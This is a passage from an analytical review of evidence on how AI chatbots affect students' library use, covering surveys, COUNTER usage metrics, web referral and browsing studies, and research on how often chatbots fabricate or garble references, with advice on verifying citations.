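Language probably explains part of this, because a chatbot can translate a difficult passage or rephrase it in simpler English, and most databases could not do this until recently. Lund and colleagues also suggest that domestic students know American library systems better, in some cases from high school. Their survey cannot separate the two explanations because it did not record students' first language, and students from Toronto and Shanghai would both count as international.

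The mix of students also limits how well the averages of 3.12 and 2.11 represent a typical American university. Most respondents were international, which raises the score for AI, and most were graduate students, which lowers it. A survey of American first-year students could give quite different averages.

### Whether AI replaces the library or Google

Many students used Google long before they used ChatGPT. If chatbots have mainly replaced Google searches, which never went through the library, the rise of AI need not mean that students use the library less.

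Several surveys suggest that students see chatbots as a kind of search engine. For *ChatGPT Is Actually My Friend* (2025), Shusas and Forte surveyed 199 students at Drexel University and interviewed eight of them. Students from various disciplines valued chatbots as an all-purpose information tool, partly because they are versatile and give a single answer, and partly because they offer emotional support. *University Students’ Use and Assessment of Chatbots as an Information Resource* (2025), which appears to report the same survey, found that students made few distinctions between chatbots and search engines for most topics. eWeek's *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'* describes an American survey in which 42% of students had used AI "like an advanced search engine".

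The CIVICA survey offers the most direct comparison. When students have difficulty with their research, 33% most often turn to a teacher, 29% to generative AI and 13% to an internet search. Touitou concludes that AI has overtaken internet searching in three years. AI is now ahead for this purpose, but any estimate of internet searching's lead three years ago is a guess, because nobody had asked these students before.

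For research in general, however, most students seem to have started using AI alongside Google rather than instead of it. Lund and colleagues sorted their respondents into two groups by satisfaction. The first group, 41% of the sample, liked search engines and was mostly dissatisfied with AI, while the other 59% were fairly satisfied with both. They emphasise that no third group preferred AI and disliked search engines. But they used k-means, a sorting method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups, so the larger group could include a small number of students who rely on AI alone. The published breakdown also contains an error. It places 65% of graduate students in the first group, and if three-quarters of the sample were graduate students, those in the first group would make up 49% of all respondents, more than the 41% reported for the whole group.

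Karabakal's Michigan survey comes closest to asking directly whether chatbots are replacing other research tools. It asked how much chatbots had influenced respondents' use of "traditional research tools" such as the university's Library Search, Google Scholar and databases, with five answers from "greatly reduced" to "greatly increased". Nearly 60% chose "no change". In Yamson and colleagues' Ghanaian survey, 58% reported no reduction, but that survey's figures are doubtful.

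The Michigan result probably understates the effect on students. The University of Michigan sent the survey to faculty, staff and library employees as well as students, and people with long-established habits are less likely to change them. Most questions were about Library Search, so the survey may have attracted its frequent users. The survey also counted Google Scholar as a traditional tool, so someone who had moved there from a library database could still answer "no change".

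One interviewee, a master's student in engineering, would ask ChatGPT for an overview of a topic, copy keywords from its answer into Google Scholar, and go back to ChatGPT when a passage in an article was confusing. Interviewees rarely used AI to find literature, and several said that invented citations made it useless for that purpose. In the survey, though, 77 people, or about one in ten, said they used AI to locate resources. The tools have improved since early 2025, so that reluctance may have weakened.

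On balance, these surveys suggest that chatbots compete first with Google, for quick explanations and for the opening stage of a project. The library could still lose readers. A Google Scholar search returns a list of articles, and a student has to open one to learn much from it. The Drexel students liked chatbots partly because they give a single answer, and a student satisfied with that answer has no need to open an article. Even students who never used the library's website would then read fewer of its articles.

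### The missing baseline

These surveys can't show that chatbots have drawn students away from the library, because none has comparable answers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 on students' choice between AI, search engines and the library. The British series began in 2024, and Clarivate compares its results with a survey also from 2024. CIVICA's universities had never used a shared survey on this subject before 2025, according to *Have Your Say*, an invitation from SNSPA, the alliance's Romanian member, to its students.

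University of Michigan Library's *How 1000+ Users’ Feedback Has Transformed Library Search* explains that the library kept its 2025 survey largely identical to one from 2022. The library can therefore track whether people find Library Search easy to use, but the questions about AI were new and have no 2022 results for comparison. NSSE also had an earlier version of its information literacy questions. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) describes how librarians revised them and tested the new version in spring 2023. A difference between old and new results could therefore come from the wording.

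Lund and colleagues note that search engines had been the dominant source of information for more than two decades before chatbots arrived. Without a baseline, Clarivate's 10% could mean a collapse in the share of students who start at the library, or no change at all. Perhaps 30% started there in 2021 and two-thirds of them have since left, or perhaps only 10% ever did and the chatbots' 31% came entirely from Google.

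Asking people whether their habits have changed, as Karabakal did, is a reasonable substitute when no earlier survey exists. But it depends on memory, and it works badly for the students librarians worry about most. An undergraduate who enrolled in autumn 2023 never did university research before ChatGPT existed, and she can truthfully report "no change" in her use of library databases if she has hardly ever opened one. COUNTER reports, which show falling use at some libraries, at least record what people opened before 2022 without relying on memory.

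## Library and publisher usage records

Usage records depend on clicks, so a library's figures can fall while its articles continue to inform students' essays through AI summaries.

Most of these records follow rules that COUNTER, a non-profit organisation, has worked on since 2002. To call their figures COUNTER-compliant under its Code of Practice, publishers and database companies must give each library standard reports on its users' activity and pass an independent audit every year (COUNTER, 2026).

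### How a COUNTER report counts use

In a guide for librarians, COUNTER (2026) compares a publisher's website to a club. Searches correspond to the people who come through the door, usage to the drinks they buy, and access denials to the people the door staff turn away.

Usage records count investigations and requests. An investigation is any interaction with an item, such as looking at an article's abstract. A request is an interaction with the full item, such as viewing or downloading the whole article. Every request also counts as an investigation.

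If the psychology student looks at an abstract and then downloads the PDF, the publisher records two total investigations and one total request. On a website that displays the full article automatically, the same two steps would produce two total requests, although she has opened only one article. COUNTER therefore also has unique counts, which include each item only once per visit. Her visit would count as one unique investigation and one unique request on either website. COUNTER usually recommends unique requests for calculating a library's cost per download, and they are also the best available measure of how many articles people open.

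The University of Rhode Island's *Usage Statistics* show 1,451,061 total requests but only 1,078,034 unique ones for the year to June 2025, and 294,352 searches. Requests far outnumber searches, probably because many people reach articles through Google Scholar or a reading list without searching the publisher's site, and because downloading a book with 17 chapters counts as 17 requests. These figures do not separate students from lecturers.

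### One AI answer under the old and new rules

In an invented example, a psychology student asks an AI search assistant on a publisher's website whether later school start times improve grades. The assistant can use the full text of the publisher's articles and writes its answer from 20 passages in eight of them. The student follows one link and opens the full article.

COUNTER's *Low usage?* (2026) explains that, under the older rules, an AI answer counts only as a search unless the user clicks through to a source. If an answer draws on eight articles and the user opens one, the library's report would show one search and one article opened. The other seven articles would not appear in the report, which makes them a case of zero-click use.

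COUNTER's April guidelines, *Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (2026), would make those seven articles visible. They put use by AI systems in a new category called "Agent", separate from ordinary human use, with five metrics of its own: AI responses, total and unique AI investigations, and total and unique AI requests.

| What happens | Older rules | April 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The student asks a question and the assistant answers | 1 search | 1 AI response |
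| The assistant uses 20 passages from eight articles | Nothing | 20 total and 8 unique AI investigations; 20 total and 8 unique AI requests |
| The student opens one article in full | 1 investigation and 1 request | 1 investigation and 1 request, under human use |

The guidelines call each passage a chunk, usually 100 to 300 words long, and count only the chunks that the AI uses in its final answer. If the assistant scanned 200 articles and used eight, the other 192 would not be counted. An AI request also requires access to the full text, so an assistant that works only from abstracts, as Primo Research Assistant does, should produce AI investigations but no AI requests.

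With these figures, a librarian could see that eight articles informed the answer and that the student opened one, but not how much reading the assistant had replaced. Without the assistant, the student might have opened all eight articles, opened only one, or given up after the first page of results.

The new metrics have support among the people who will use them. COUNTER (2026) reports that 97.5% of respondents to its consultation saw value in the "Agent" category. But publishers do not have to provide these metrics, auditors do not check them, and librarians see them only on request. They are absent from the ready-made "standard views" of the reports, on which many libraries still rely, according to COUNTER's *Looking back on UKSG 2026* (2026). In *Measuring Usage in the Age of AI*, COUNTER's executive director, Tasha Mellins-Cohen, thought it unlikely that publishers would introduce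 the metrics much before the end of 2026.

The guidelines are also designed mainly for AI tools on publishers' own websites. If the student puts the same question to ChatGPT, the library's COUNTER reports record nothing unless she follows a link to a publisher. Urberg and Bendall argue that such use has moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. They want AI companies to report both "AI reads", the sources a tool consults, and "AI citations", the smaller number it cites in its answer. Urberg and Bendall both work for companies with an interest in the idea, one of which sells usage analytics and the other an AI research tool. In September, COUNTER (2026) was still working on the second phase of its guidance, which covers outside tools.

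### The fall in 2025

Many libraries' COUNTER reports showed less human use in 2025 than in 2024, while publishers saw large spikes in raw traffic, which includes visits by bots (programs that visit websites automatically). Mellins-Cohen concludes that AI systems probably caused the spikes. COUNTER reports have always excluded bots, so the use they record can fall while raw traffic rises. Hansen (2026) reports in *The User Has Changed. Has Scholarly Publishing?* that in the first ten weeks of 2026, about half of the traffic to Silverchair, a company that hosts journals for publishers, did not come from people in the usual sense.

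The fall seems to have been widespread. Participants in COUNTER's two sessions at the 2026 conference of UKSG, a British association for libraries and publishers, were in "near-universal agreement" that use had decreased in 2025. COUNTER thinks increased reliance on AI is mostly responsible.

Its most specific evidence is that libraries that had licensed AI tools, such as ProQuest Research Assistant or Google's Gemini, seemed to see larger falls than those that still encouraged students and staff to use licensed content directly. We would expect this if AI summaries replace reading. But the two groups differed in what they encouraged as well as what they bought, and students at a university that pays for AI tools may already have used chatbots heavily. Tracking the same libraries before and after they bought an AI tool, and comparing them with similar libraries that did not buy one, would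 give stronger evidence.

COUNTER's statements also give no figures for how far use fell, how many libraries reported a fall, or how much larger the falls were where libraries had licensed AI. A 3% fall and a 30% fall would both fit its account, though they would mean very different things for students.

Published figures from elsewhere are scarce. Graham Anderson, head of sales and marketing at Royal Society Publishing, reports in a blog post that the publisher's global article downloads were 15% lower than in the same period a year earlier. The post is undated, but its mention of COUNTER's latest major rule change suggests it refers to 2025. The downloads include those by professional scientists, so the figure for students could be higher or lower.

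Among University of Michigan Library survey respondents, excluding library employees, the share who used Library Search at least weekly fell from 65% in 2022 to 52% in 2025. These figures are self-reported, not usage records, and cover only one search tool. The decline could also reflect a move to Google Scholar.

### Other explanations for the fall

Anderson doesn't claim to know why downloads fell. The main possible causes given in the blog post are open access, AI summaries and changes to Google's search engine. The Royal Society had seen no increase in access denials and heard no complaints from readers about access, so it is unlikely that large numbers of libraries had cancelled their subscriptions.

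Anyone can read an open-access article for free. A student can open one at home without logging in, and the publisher then cannot credit the visit to her library. The standard report called TR_J1 also excludes open-access articles and shows only subscription content. If a journal makes half its articles free, its TR_J1 figures may drop sharply even though students read as much as before. When libraries complain of low use, COUNTER asks about this first.

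Open access explains a fall at a single library better than it explains the Royal Society's global figure. A reader who downloads a free article from the publisher's website still adds to the publisher's total, whether or not she has logged in. Open access lowers that total only if she gets a copy somewhere else, such as a university repository.

**Changed counting rules** also complicate the comparison. Release 5.1 of the Code of Practice took effect in January 2025, and COUNTER (2026) announced a little over a year later that more than 80% of report providers were complying with it. Comparing 2024 with 2025 may therefore mix two sets of rules. But the best-known change would tend to raise the figures. COUNTER's *Appendix B* explains that providers must now report each book chapter as a separate item, and that some librarians have been puzzled by an apparent rise in book use. This change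 cannot explain the fall in journal article downloads.

**Bot blocking** could lower the figures without any change in human behaviour. Some publishing platforms have installed Cloudflare software to keep out suspected bots, and the Royal Society has received assurances that the software does not affect people. But if the platforms previously counted some bots as readers, blocking them would lower the figures by correcting that overcount.

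Blocking can also reduce visits by real readers, because a chatbot that cannot reach an article is less likely to link to it. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, blocked all AI crawlers in early 2024 and let selected ones back in from autumn 2025. According to Hansen, visits from ChatGPT then began to rise towards the number from Google Scholar.

Enrolment also affects a library's total use, though Anderson does not list it among the suspected causes. Boyd and colleagues list falling enrolment among the pressures on American universities, and report that library spending per student at four-year institutions has dropped by 20%. Fewer students open fewer articles, and libraries with smaller budgets buy fewer journals. A library can correct for falling enrolment by dividing its unique requests by the number of students enrolled. In its statements, COUNTER does not say whether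 the libraries did this.

Enrolment and open access usually change gradually, so neither convincingly explains a fall that so many libraries and publishers noticed in the same year. AI summaries fit the timing better, because ChatGPT gained a search feature with linked sources in late 2024 and search engines were also adding AI answers. Anderson lists changes to Google as a separate explanation, but the two may partly overlap, since a student can get an AI summary from Google without choosing to use AI.

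### What zero-click use replaces

*Zero-Click Readership* (2026) is an essay by Roohi Ghosh of the publishing-services company Cactus Communications, published on *The Scholarly Kitchen*, a blog about academic publishing. Ghosh argues that readers who move between papers notice inconsistencies and puzzle over the methods, while readers who stop at an AI overview accept what they read there. The essay offers no data, but it plausibly links opening fewer sources to engaging less with them.

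That link depends on what the AI summary replaces. Some students who now stop at a summary would once have read the article, while others would have only glanced at the abstract. COUNTER reports could help distinguish these cases. If summaries mostly replace a glance at the abstract, investigations should fall while requests hold fairly steady, but if they replace opening the article, requests should fall too. The Royal Society's figure is for downloads, which suggests that the loss extends beyond abstract views, at least for that publisher.

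Hansen reports an apparently contrary trend at Oxford University Press, where the average visit became about 30% longer even as fewer people arrived from other websites. Its product director, Tanya Laplante, calls this a sorting effect, in which casual readers make do with ChatGPT and more serious ones still come to check the published version. If so, the longer average is not evidence that anyone reads more, because the average rises when people who would have stayed for 20 seconds stop coming, even if everyone else behaves as before.

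The publisher's AI-assisted search also produces more clicks than its keyword search. Users click on a result after 14% of initial AI queries and up to 40% once they have asked follow-up questions, compared with 9% of keyword searches. People who ask follow-up questions are probably already more interested, and people who try several keywords before finding something lower the keyword rate even though they eventually succeed. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that AI search tools always keep readers away from sources. Hansen is Silverchair's vice-president of marketing, and both Silverchair and the press have an interest in showing that such tools work.

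The largest recent study of the subject is *Taming the Crocodile*, by Kudos, a company that helps publishers and researchers promote their work. The title refers to the "Crocodile Effect", which UKSG's *Major publishers partner with Kudos to examine zero-click and AI search risks* describes as the growing gap between how often content appears in search engines and how often people click through to it. Kudos surveyed 11,500 researchers and 200 librarians, reviewed more than 300 sources, and had released its first findings by July 2026.

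Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds* shows that the third combines the one in ten researchers who begin directly in an AI tool with a further 25% who begin in a general search engine, where AI answers are increasingly common. The second group is counted by where its members start, whether or not they read or used an AI answer. It would include someone who types a journal's name into Google and clicks on the first link. The one-in-ten figure is firmer, and it doubles among early-career researchers.

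That is much lower than the 31% of students in Clarivate's survey who start in a general AI assistant. The two surveys had different respondents and may have used different wording, but the gap suggests that findings about researchers may not apply to undergraduates.

Kudos also found that 40% of researchers and 46% of students believe that people write or curate the AI overviews in search engines. A student who believes this has less reason to open the sources and check. So the misunderstanding could reduce engagement even among students who are careful about ChatGPT.

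The librarians in the study reported declining use of primary sources. Their reports agree with COUNTER's account but do not measure the decline, and some of the same librarians may have contributed to both. NISO's *Taming the Crocodile Project Releases Phase I Report* (2026), a summary from an American standards organisation, says only that many librarians reported a fall. In the next phase, Kudos plans to examine the effect on publishers' usage and revenue. The project's sponsors have a stake in what it finds. Kudos' *Elsevier, Wiley, BMJ Group, American Physical Society and Oxford University Press join* (2026) lists the five in its title and five others, including Springer Nature and Silverchair.

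Falling usage counts can also affect students who never use AI. A librarian commenting on Ghosh's essay wrote that renewals are hard to justify when campus use is low, especially as budgets shrink. If libraries cancel journals because students read AI summaries instead, fewer journals will be available to students who want to read the originals.

### Visitors whom chatbots send to a library

COUNTER reports show a library what its users opened but not what led them there. Web analytics can show this when a visitor arrives by clicking a link. Kim and Stanislaw used Google Analytics to trace where visitors to seven Drexel University library websites came from, and identified 20 AI platforms that had sent people there. ChatGPT was the largest source, with 85% of the AI-referred traffic in October 2025, the study's final month.

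AI referral traffic was small but growing quickly. ChatGPT's referrals rose by 78% in September 2025 and by another 47% in October, after the release of GPT-5 in August. Kim and Stanislaw acknowledge that the start of the academic year may also have contributed. Overall, 2% of visitors to the repository of Drexel's own research came through AI, but this figure averages a long period with few such visitors and a short one with many more. Of the 94,937 visitors to the library's subject guides, 688 (less than 1%) came through AI.

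These numbers are probably too low. When someone follows a link from a chatbot's phone or desktop app, the app may not send the library's website any information about where the visitor came from. The study also leaves out AI features inside databases. Referrals count only people who click a link, and few participants in one experiment clicked any of a chatbot's links.

Kim and Stanislaw then compared how people behaved in the repository according to how they had reached it.

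| Where visitors came from | Visitors | Average seconds per visit | Pages viewed per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2,396 | 21.8 | 1.9 |
| Google Scholar | 17,582 | 24.0 | 1.4 |
| Google | 124,371 | 33.6 | 2.6 |
| Bing | 2,942 | 41.3 | 3.4 |
| The library's discovery service | 821 | 71.7 | 7.1 |
| Drexel's online course system | 574 | 127.2 | 9.5 |

Visitors from Google Scholar, an established tool for academic research, stayed hardly any longer than those from ChatGPT, so the short visits from ChatGPT don't show that chatbots make people careless. Both tools tend to send people straight to a particular item. People who arrive from the discovery service or a course page are often in the middle of a longer search and go on to look at other items.

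The length of a visit doesn't measure thought either. A student might download a thesis in 15 seconds and spend the evening reading it, while another might leave a page open for two minutes while doing something else. Kim and Stanislaw suggest that people use ChatGPT's links to quickly check a particular source. If they are right, some of these short visits are the kind of checking that librarians want students to do.

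The repository had about six times as many visitors as Drexel has students (20,868) and staff (5,970) combined, so many of them were probably from outside the university, even though Google Analytics can count one person several times if they use several devices. Kim and Stanislaw think AI systems send so many people to theses and dissertations because these are free to read and have stable web addresses and well-organised descriptions. The journals a library subscribes to, by contrast, are mostly not free to read.

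The study's totals do not quite agree. One table gives 2,836 repository visitors from ChatGPT and another gives 2,396. The first table also shows 292 people going from ChatGPT to the library's main website, but the text gives 290 for all AI platforms together. A person who used two chatbots may be counted under both, but that would not explain either discrepancy. The discrepancies make little difference to the main result. Adding up every AI platform's repository visitors in the first table gives 3,530 rather than 2,997, which would still be only about 2% of the total.

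### Browsing before and after people adopt AI

Drexel's records cover only people who reached the library. Finding out whether people who take up chatbots visit fewer websites in general requires tracking individuals' browsing. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used records from Comscore, a company that tracks the browsing of a large panel of Americans. The study identified 4,394 people who became regular chatbot users between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared their browsing in the weeks before and after with that of people who had not yet become regular users.

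The new users then visited more websites each week. Their use of search engines also rose at first and then declined, though the later estimates are imprecise. This is evidence against the simplest version of the bypass claim, that people who get answers from a chatbot stop going anywhere else.

Gholami and colleagues point out that people may take up a chatbot when they face a complicated task that requires many websites anyway, such as planning a move or starting a research project. Their results are therefore not strong evidence that chatbots cause people to explore. The researchers describe the results as changes around the time of adoption rather than as the effect of a single cause. They cite a 2025 study by Padilla and colleagues, which also used Comscore data and found that people searched less, and visited some types of website less, after adopting AI.

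Gholami and colleagues paid 308 Chrome users to install software that recorded the pages they visited. Among those who used chatbots, browsing sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine included an average of 20.8 websites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with a search engine alone and about six for sessions with a chatbot alone. The last figure is weaker evidence for the librarians' worry than it appears, because chatbot-only sessions were also much shorter. Once the researchers accounted for length and compared sessions by the same person, the difference between chatbot-only and search-only sessions was no longer statistically significant. Combined sessions still included about two more websites than search-only ones.

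The pattern was similar for AI overviews in search engines. Search-only sessions with at least one overview included an average of 17.2 websites, compared with 12.1 in sessions without one. Google tends to show overviews for complex questions, which lead people to more websites anyway, but a smaller difference remained after adjustment.

The sessions are a poor match for research tasks. A session ends after half an hour of inactivity, and the typical session with a search engine lasted nearly two hours. Someone could read an AI overview about sleep and school grades, open none of its sources, and then visit a dozen shops and news sites, which would all count toward the total.

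The 308 participants were also not chosen to represent students. They were Chrome users, most of them recruited through Facebook advertisements, and had to be adults who had recently shopped online. The study's measure would also count an undergraduate as exploring the web more broadly if they replaced three journal articles with a chatbot's summary and spent the time saved on YouTube, Reddit, Amazon and Wikipedia.

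## Studies of the references students and AI produce

Reference lists show what browsing data and COUNTER reports cannot: which sources end up in an essay, or at least which ones students choose to name. Researchers were already studying these lists when the web was new and teachers feared that it would draw students away from the library.

### Term papers at Cornell, 1996 to 2001

In *Effect of the Web on Undergraduate Citation Behavior*, Davis (2003) followed an introductory economics course at Cornell University. Teams of four or five students each wrote a term paper on a question drawn from recent business news. Davis sorted the sources in their bibliographies into books, scholarly journals, magazines, newspapers, websites and other material.

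Between 1996 and 1999, as internet access spread through student dormitories, the bibliographies grew longer but less scholarly. Newspapers and websites accounted for all the growth, while the number of books and journal articles fell. The professor then gave students spoken advice about suitable sources, but it had no visible effect. In 2001 he introduced a written rule that at least five sources had to be scholarly, and that teaching assistants would check every reference and penalise projects that fell short.

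| Year | Papers | Websites as a share of all sources | Web references that led straight to the document six months later | Guidance from the professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 67 | 9% | Not checked at six months | Give complete references |
| 1999 | 69 | 21% | 55% | The same |
| 2000 | 63 | 22% | 65% | Spoken advice on scholarly sources |
| 2001 | 69 | 13% | 82% | Written minimum, with penalties |

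In 2001 the number of scholarly sources returned to its 1996 level, but students also kept citing news and websites. The average bibliography had grown from 11.3 sources to 14.4, so scholarly work probably still made up a smaller share than in 1996. Books had dropped from 30% of sources to 16%.

Davis had no comparison class that went without the rule, and the 2001 result covers one year at one Ivy League university. Still, the trend reversed in the year the rule took effect, after gentler advice had failed. It is therefore risky to blame or credit a technology for a change in students' bibliographies without knowing what their teachers asked for.

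The rule also changed what students cited, but they may not have read everything they cited. A team one article short the night before the deadline could have added one after reading only its abstract. A chatbot can now fill the same quota of five scholarly references in seconds, so meeting the quota is weaker evidence of engagement than it was in 2001.

### Student papers since ChatGPT

Davis could measure the web's effect because he had papers from 1996. *Government Information Use by First-Year Undergraduate Students* (Sung and Deeke, 2025) analysed 136 persuasive papers from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, all from autumn 2023, so it has no earlier papers for comparison. Academic sources made up 29% of the 1,704 references, or between three and four per paper, although the assignment did not require any particular type of source. News made up about a third and books only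 1.9%.

A year after ChatGPT's release, these first-year students were clearly still using scholarly sources. But they had just had a library class on searching an academic database, and we can't tell from the papers how they found each source, because a bibliography entry looks the same whether the article came from a chatbot or the library's discovery service.

Sung and Deeke could make a rough comparison with the past only for government sources. About 45% of the Illinois papers cited at least one, close to the 42% of students who did so in an earlier study of bibliographies from 2003 to 2006. But the earlier students had heard a librarian recommend government sources. The comparison is also weak evidence about subscription journals, because most government sources are free online. Measuring AI's effect the way Davis measured the web's would require papers from one course, written under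 the same instructions, from before and after November 2022.

In *Credible or Constructed?*, Bowman, Carroll and colleagues (2025) gathered 188 worksheets containing 512 AI-generated references from an information literacy course at the Florida Institute of Technology. They also surveyed 156 students about how much they trusted such tools. References from an exercise like this are evidence of the chatbot's accuracy, but not of what the same students would have cited in an essay.

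A project at the University of Michigan followed references from chatbots through to students' final work. Students in two upper-level chemistry courses wrote essays with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot. A librarian had warned them about fabricated references, and they had to check every reference the chatbot gave them.

The project has published two counts. The first, *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature* (Sevryugina and Vargas, 2025), classified 483 references: 262 (54%) were real and correctly cited, 96 (20%) were real but had mistakes in the details, and 125 (26%) were fabricated. A later account, University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, covers 456 references and reports that 47% had "at least one fabricated element", typically a wrong year, issue or volume. That 47% is not the share of articles that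 chatbots invented, which the first count suggests is about a quarter.

Checking took many students more than an hour. One student found that none of the articles the chatbot cited existed, and had to find new ones to support the essay. Some students became less interested in using AI for later assignments. Others grew curious and began to search chemistry databases more strategically, so a bad chatbot answer can lead students to use library resources.

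Yet fabricated references remained in 49% of the final reports, even though the instructors had told students to verify and correct their bibliographies. The library uses "fabricated" loosely, so some of these reports may have contained only a wrong volume number. Even so, many students did not finish a check they knew was part of the assignment. The library suggests this may be due to time pressure, overconfidence or disengagement, but it is impossible to tell from the essays which mattered most.

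The 49% also comes from an unusual situation, because the assignment required students to start with a chatbot's references, whereas the people Karabakal interviewed at the same university rarely used AI to find literature. No comparison group of students compiled their own bibliographies, so we do not know how many mistakes the class would have made without AI.

### How often newer models invent references

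The Michigan students used models that are now old, and fabrication rates have changed quickly. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites early research in which 55% of references from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% of those from GPT-4.

Publication delays make old figures look current. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* that 70% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. But the participating librarians ran their searches in August and September 2024, mostly with free versions. Even in 2024, only 3% of the references from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, were fabricated.

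Whether a model can search the web still matters. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web access to supply it. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of any model, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give.

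This test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, which the researchers then removed. For those passages, the model had no original article to recall and could succeed only by naming a real paper.

Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 an easier task. They supplied the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without web access. They could match 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model did little reasoning before it answered, and 84.8% when it did more. Some of the rest were near matches. They could not trace 12.4% of all the references with less reasoning and 6.8% with more, though they point out that a work they could not match may still exist.

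Tools that search usually do much better:

- In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), none of the five AI searches that the researchers scored produced an invented reference. They excluded a sixth search from the scoring, and it included one article that does not exist.
- *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references from models of mid-2025 and found that 3% were fabricated. ChatGPT's deep research mode fabricated none.
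- In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a test of surgical information, five of nine AI models invented no references. Grok 3 invented 34% of its references, while its successor, Grok 4, invented none.

Wrong details are now a more common problem than fabrication. In the physics test, 64% of the references were to real works but had at least one error. Similarly, in orthopaedics, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.1% of 2,736 references were fabricated and fewer than half of the total were entirely correct.

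Web links are less reliable than the best of these results suggest. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten AI tools, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the tool, 3% to 13% of the links did not work and were not in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some may have led to real pages that have since disappeared. Web references were already disappearing long before chatbots. When Davis checked the web references from 1996 after three and a half years, he could not find 53% of the documents anywhere online.

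About 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep research mode had probably never existed, compared with 13.3% from Google's. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a program for testing links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each model. Much of this problem therefore seems fixable if companies build the check into their products.

The risk also depends on what a student asks for. According to *GhostCite* (2026), models get well-known papers right most often and invent recent ones most often, which is a problem for students whose lecturers want recent sources. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested searches in cardiology and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), nine of them on one new and broad topic.

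A student who asks a current chatbot with web search for ten articles on school start times, a well-studied subject, will therefore probably get ten real ones, with mistakes in some of the details. If she asks for 30 recent articles on a narrow question, or if the chatbot answers from its training alone, she has much more reason to doubt the references. Students at the end of 2026 may also have better models than any in these tests, since the newest model in Topaz and colleagues' comparison came out in May.

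### Checking a suspect reference

Suppose a chatbot gives the psychology student a reference to a 2023 article on later school start times, by two well-known sleep researchers, in volume 94 of a real journal. The reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier that should lead to the article online.

A reader checking a reference can try the DOI first because it takes only a few seconds. If it fails, the chatbot may have invented the article or just got a digit wrong. If it works, the reader still has to check that the title on the page matches the reference. Topaz and colleagues found that a model had given the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier that belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

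Next she searches for the exact title, in quotation marks, in the library's discovery service and Google Scholar. Marydee Ojala, who edits a magazine for professional searchers, recommends this step but warns in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (2026) that it is not foolproof, because fabricated references turn up in Google Scholar too. The student therefore needs to find the article itself, or at least its page on the publisher's website, and not just another mention of it.

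If the title search fails, she opens the journal's website and looks through volume 94. If a different article appears on the pages she expected, at least one detail in the reference is wrong. Last, she checks each researcher's list of publications. She may find a similar article with a slightly different title, which means the chatbot has garbled a real reference. If neither researcher lists anything like it, the chatbot probably invented the article.

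For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers checked whether references were real by searching Google Scholar, then searching for the full list of authors, then for the full title. They repeated the process in several other databases before looking through the journal issue. They counted a reference as real if they could trace it to an actual work, even if the volume or page numbers were wrong, though a marker would probably be stricter about those errors.

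None of this can prove that an article does not exist. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, head of reference services at Michigan State University's library, says she can tell people, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it".

Partly correct references are harder to catch than wholly invented ones, which usually fail the first serious check. A partly correct reference passes some checks, and each one it passes gives a busy student a reason to stop checking.

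| What is wrong | What a quick check suggests | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The article is real, but some authors or page numbers are not | A title search finds the article | Comparing each detail with the article's first page |
| The title is real, but the identifier belongs to another article | The identifier opens a genuine article | Reading the title of the article that opens |
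| The article is invented, but its authors and journal are real | Searches for the authors and the journal both succeed | Looking in the journal issue |
| The article is real but does not support the claim | Every check succeeds | Reading the article |

Wrong co-authors are especially easy to miss. When models in Topaz and colleagues' test cited a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right in 97% of cases and the year in 96%, but the list of authors in only 52%. They typically got the first author right and invented the others. Many citation styles shorten a long list of authors to the first author's name and "et al.", so the citations in an essay's text can look correct even when the bibliography lists people who had no part in the research.

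Some errors also do more harm than others. If a citation adds an invented co-author to a real article, a reader can still find the article, and its evidence is unaffected. But a student's claim has no support if the cited article is invented, even when the named researcher is real. Readers will not recognize the fabrication from the title, since every fabricated title that Ettien and colleagues saw looked relevant to the topic.

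### Requests for works that do not exist

Within months of ChatGPT's release, librarians began to notice fabricated references among the sources people asked them to find. In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), the librarian Rebecca Schneider describes a researcher's request for a 1970s journal article that did not exist. The journal, issue and date were real, and the supposed author was a noted historian of American law.

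The article was not in the print or digital edition of the journal. Schneider tried the journal database JSTOR and the worldwide library catalogue WorldCat. She went through the endnotes of the historian's other books while a colleague searched printed indexes. Finally she reread the only piece that cited the article, a 300-word post on a news website, and recognised the style of ChatGPT. Two of the three scholarly works listed in the post did not exist.

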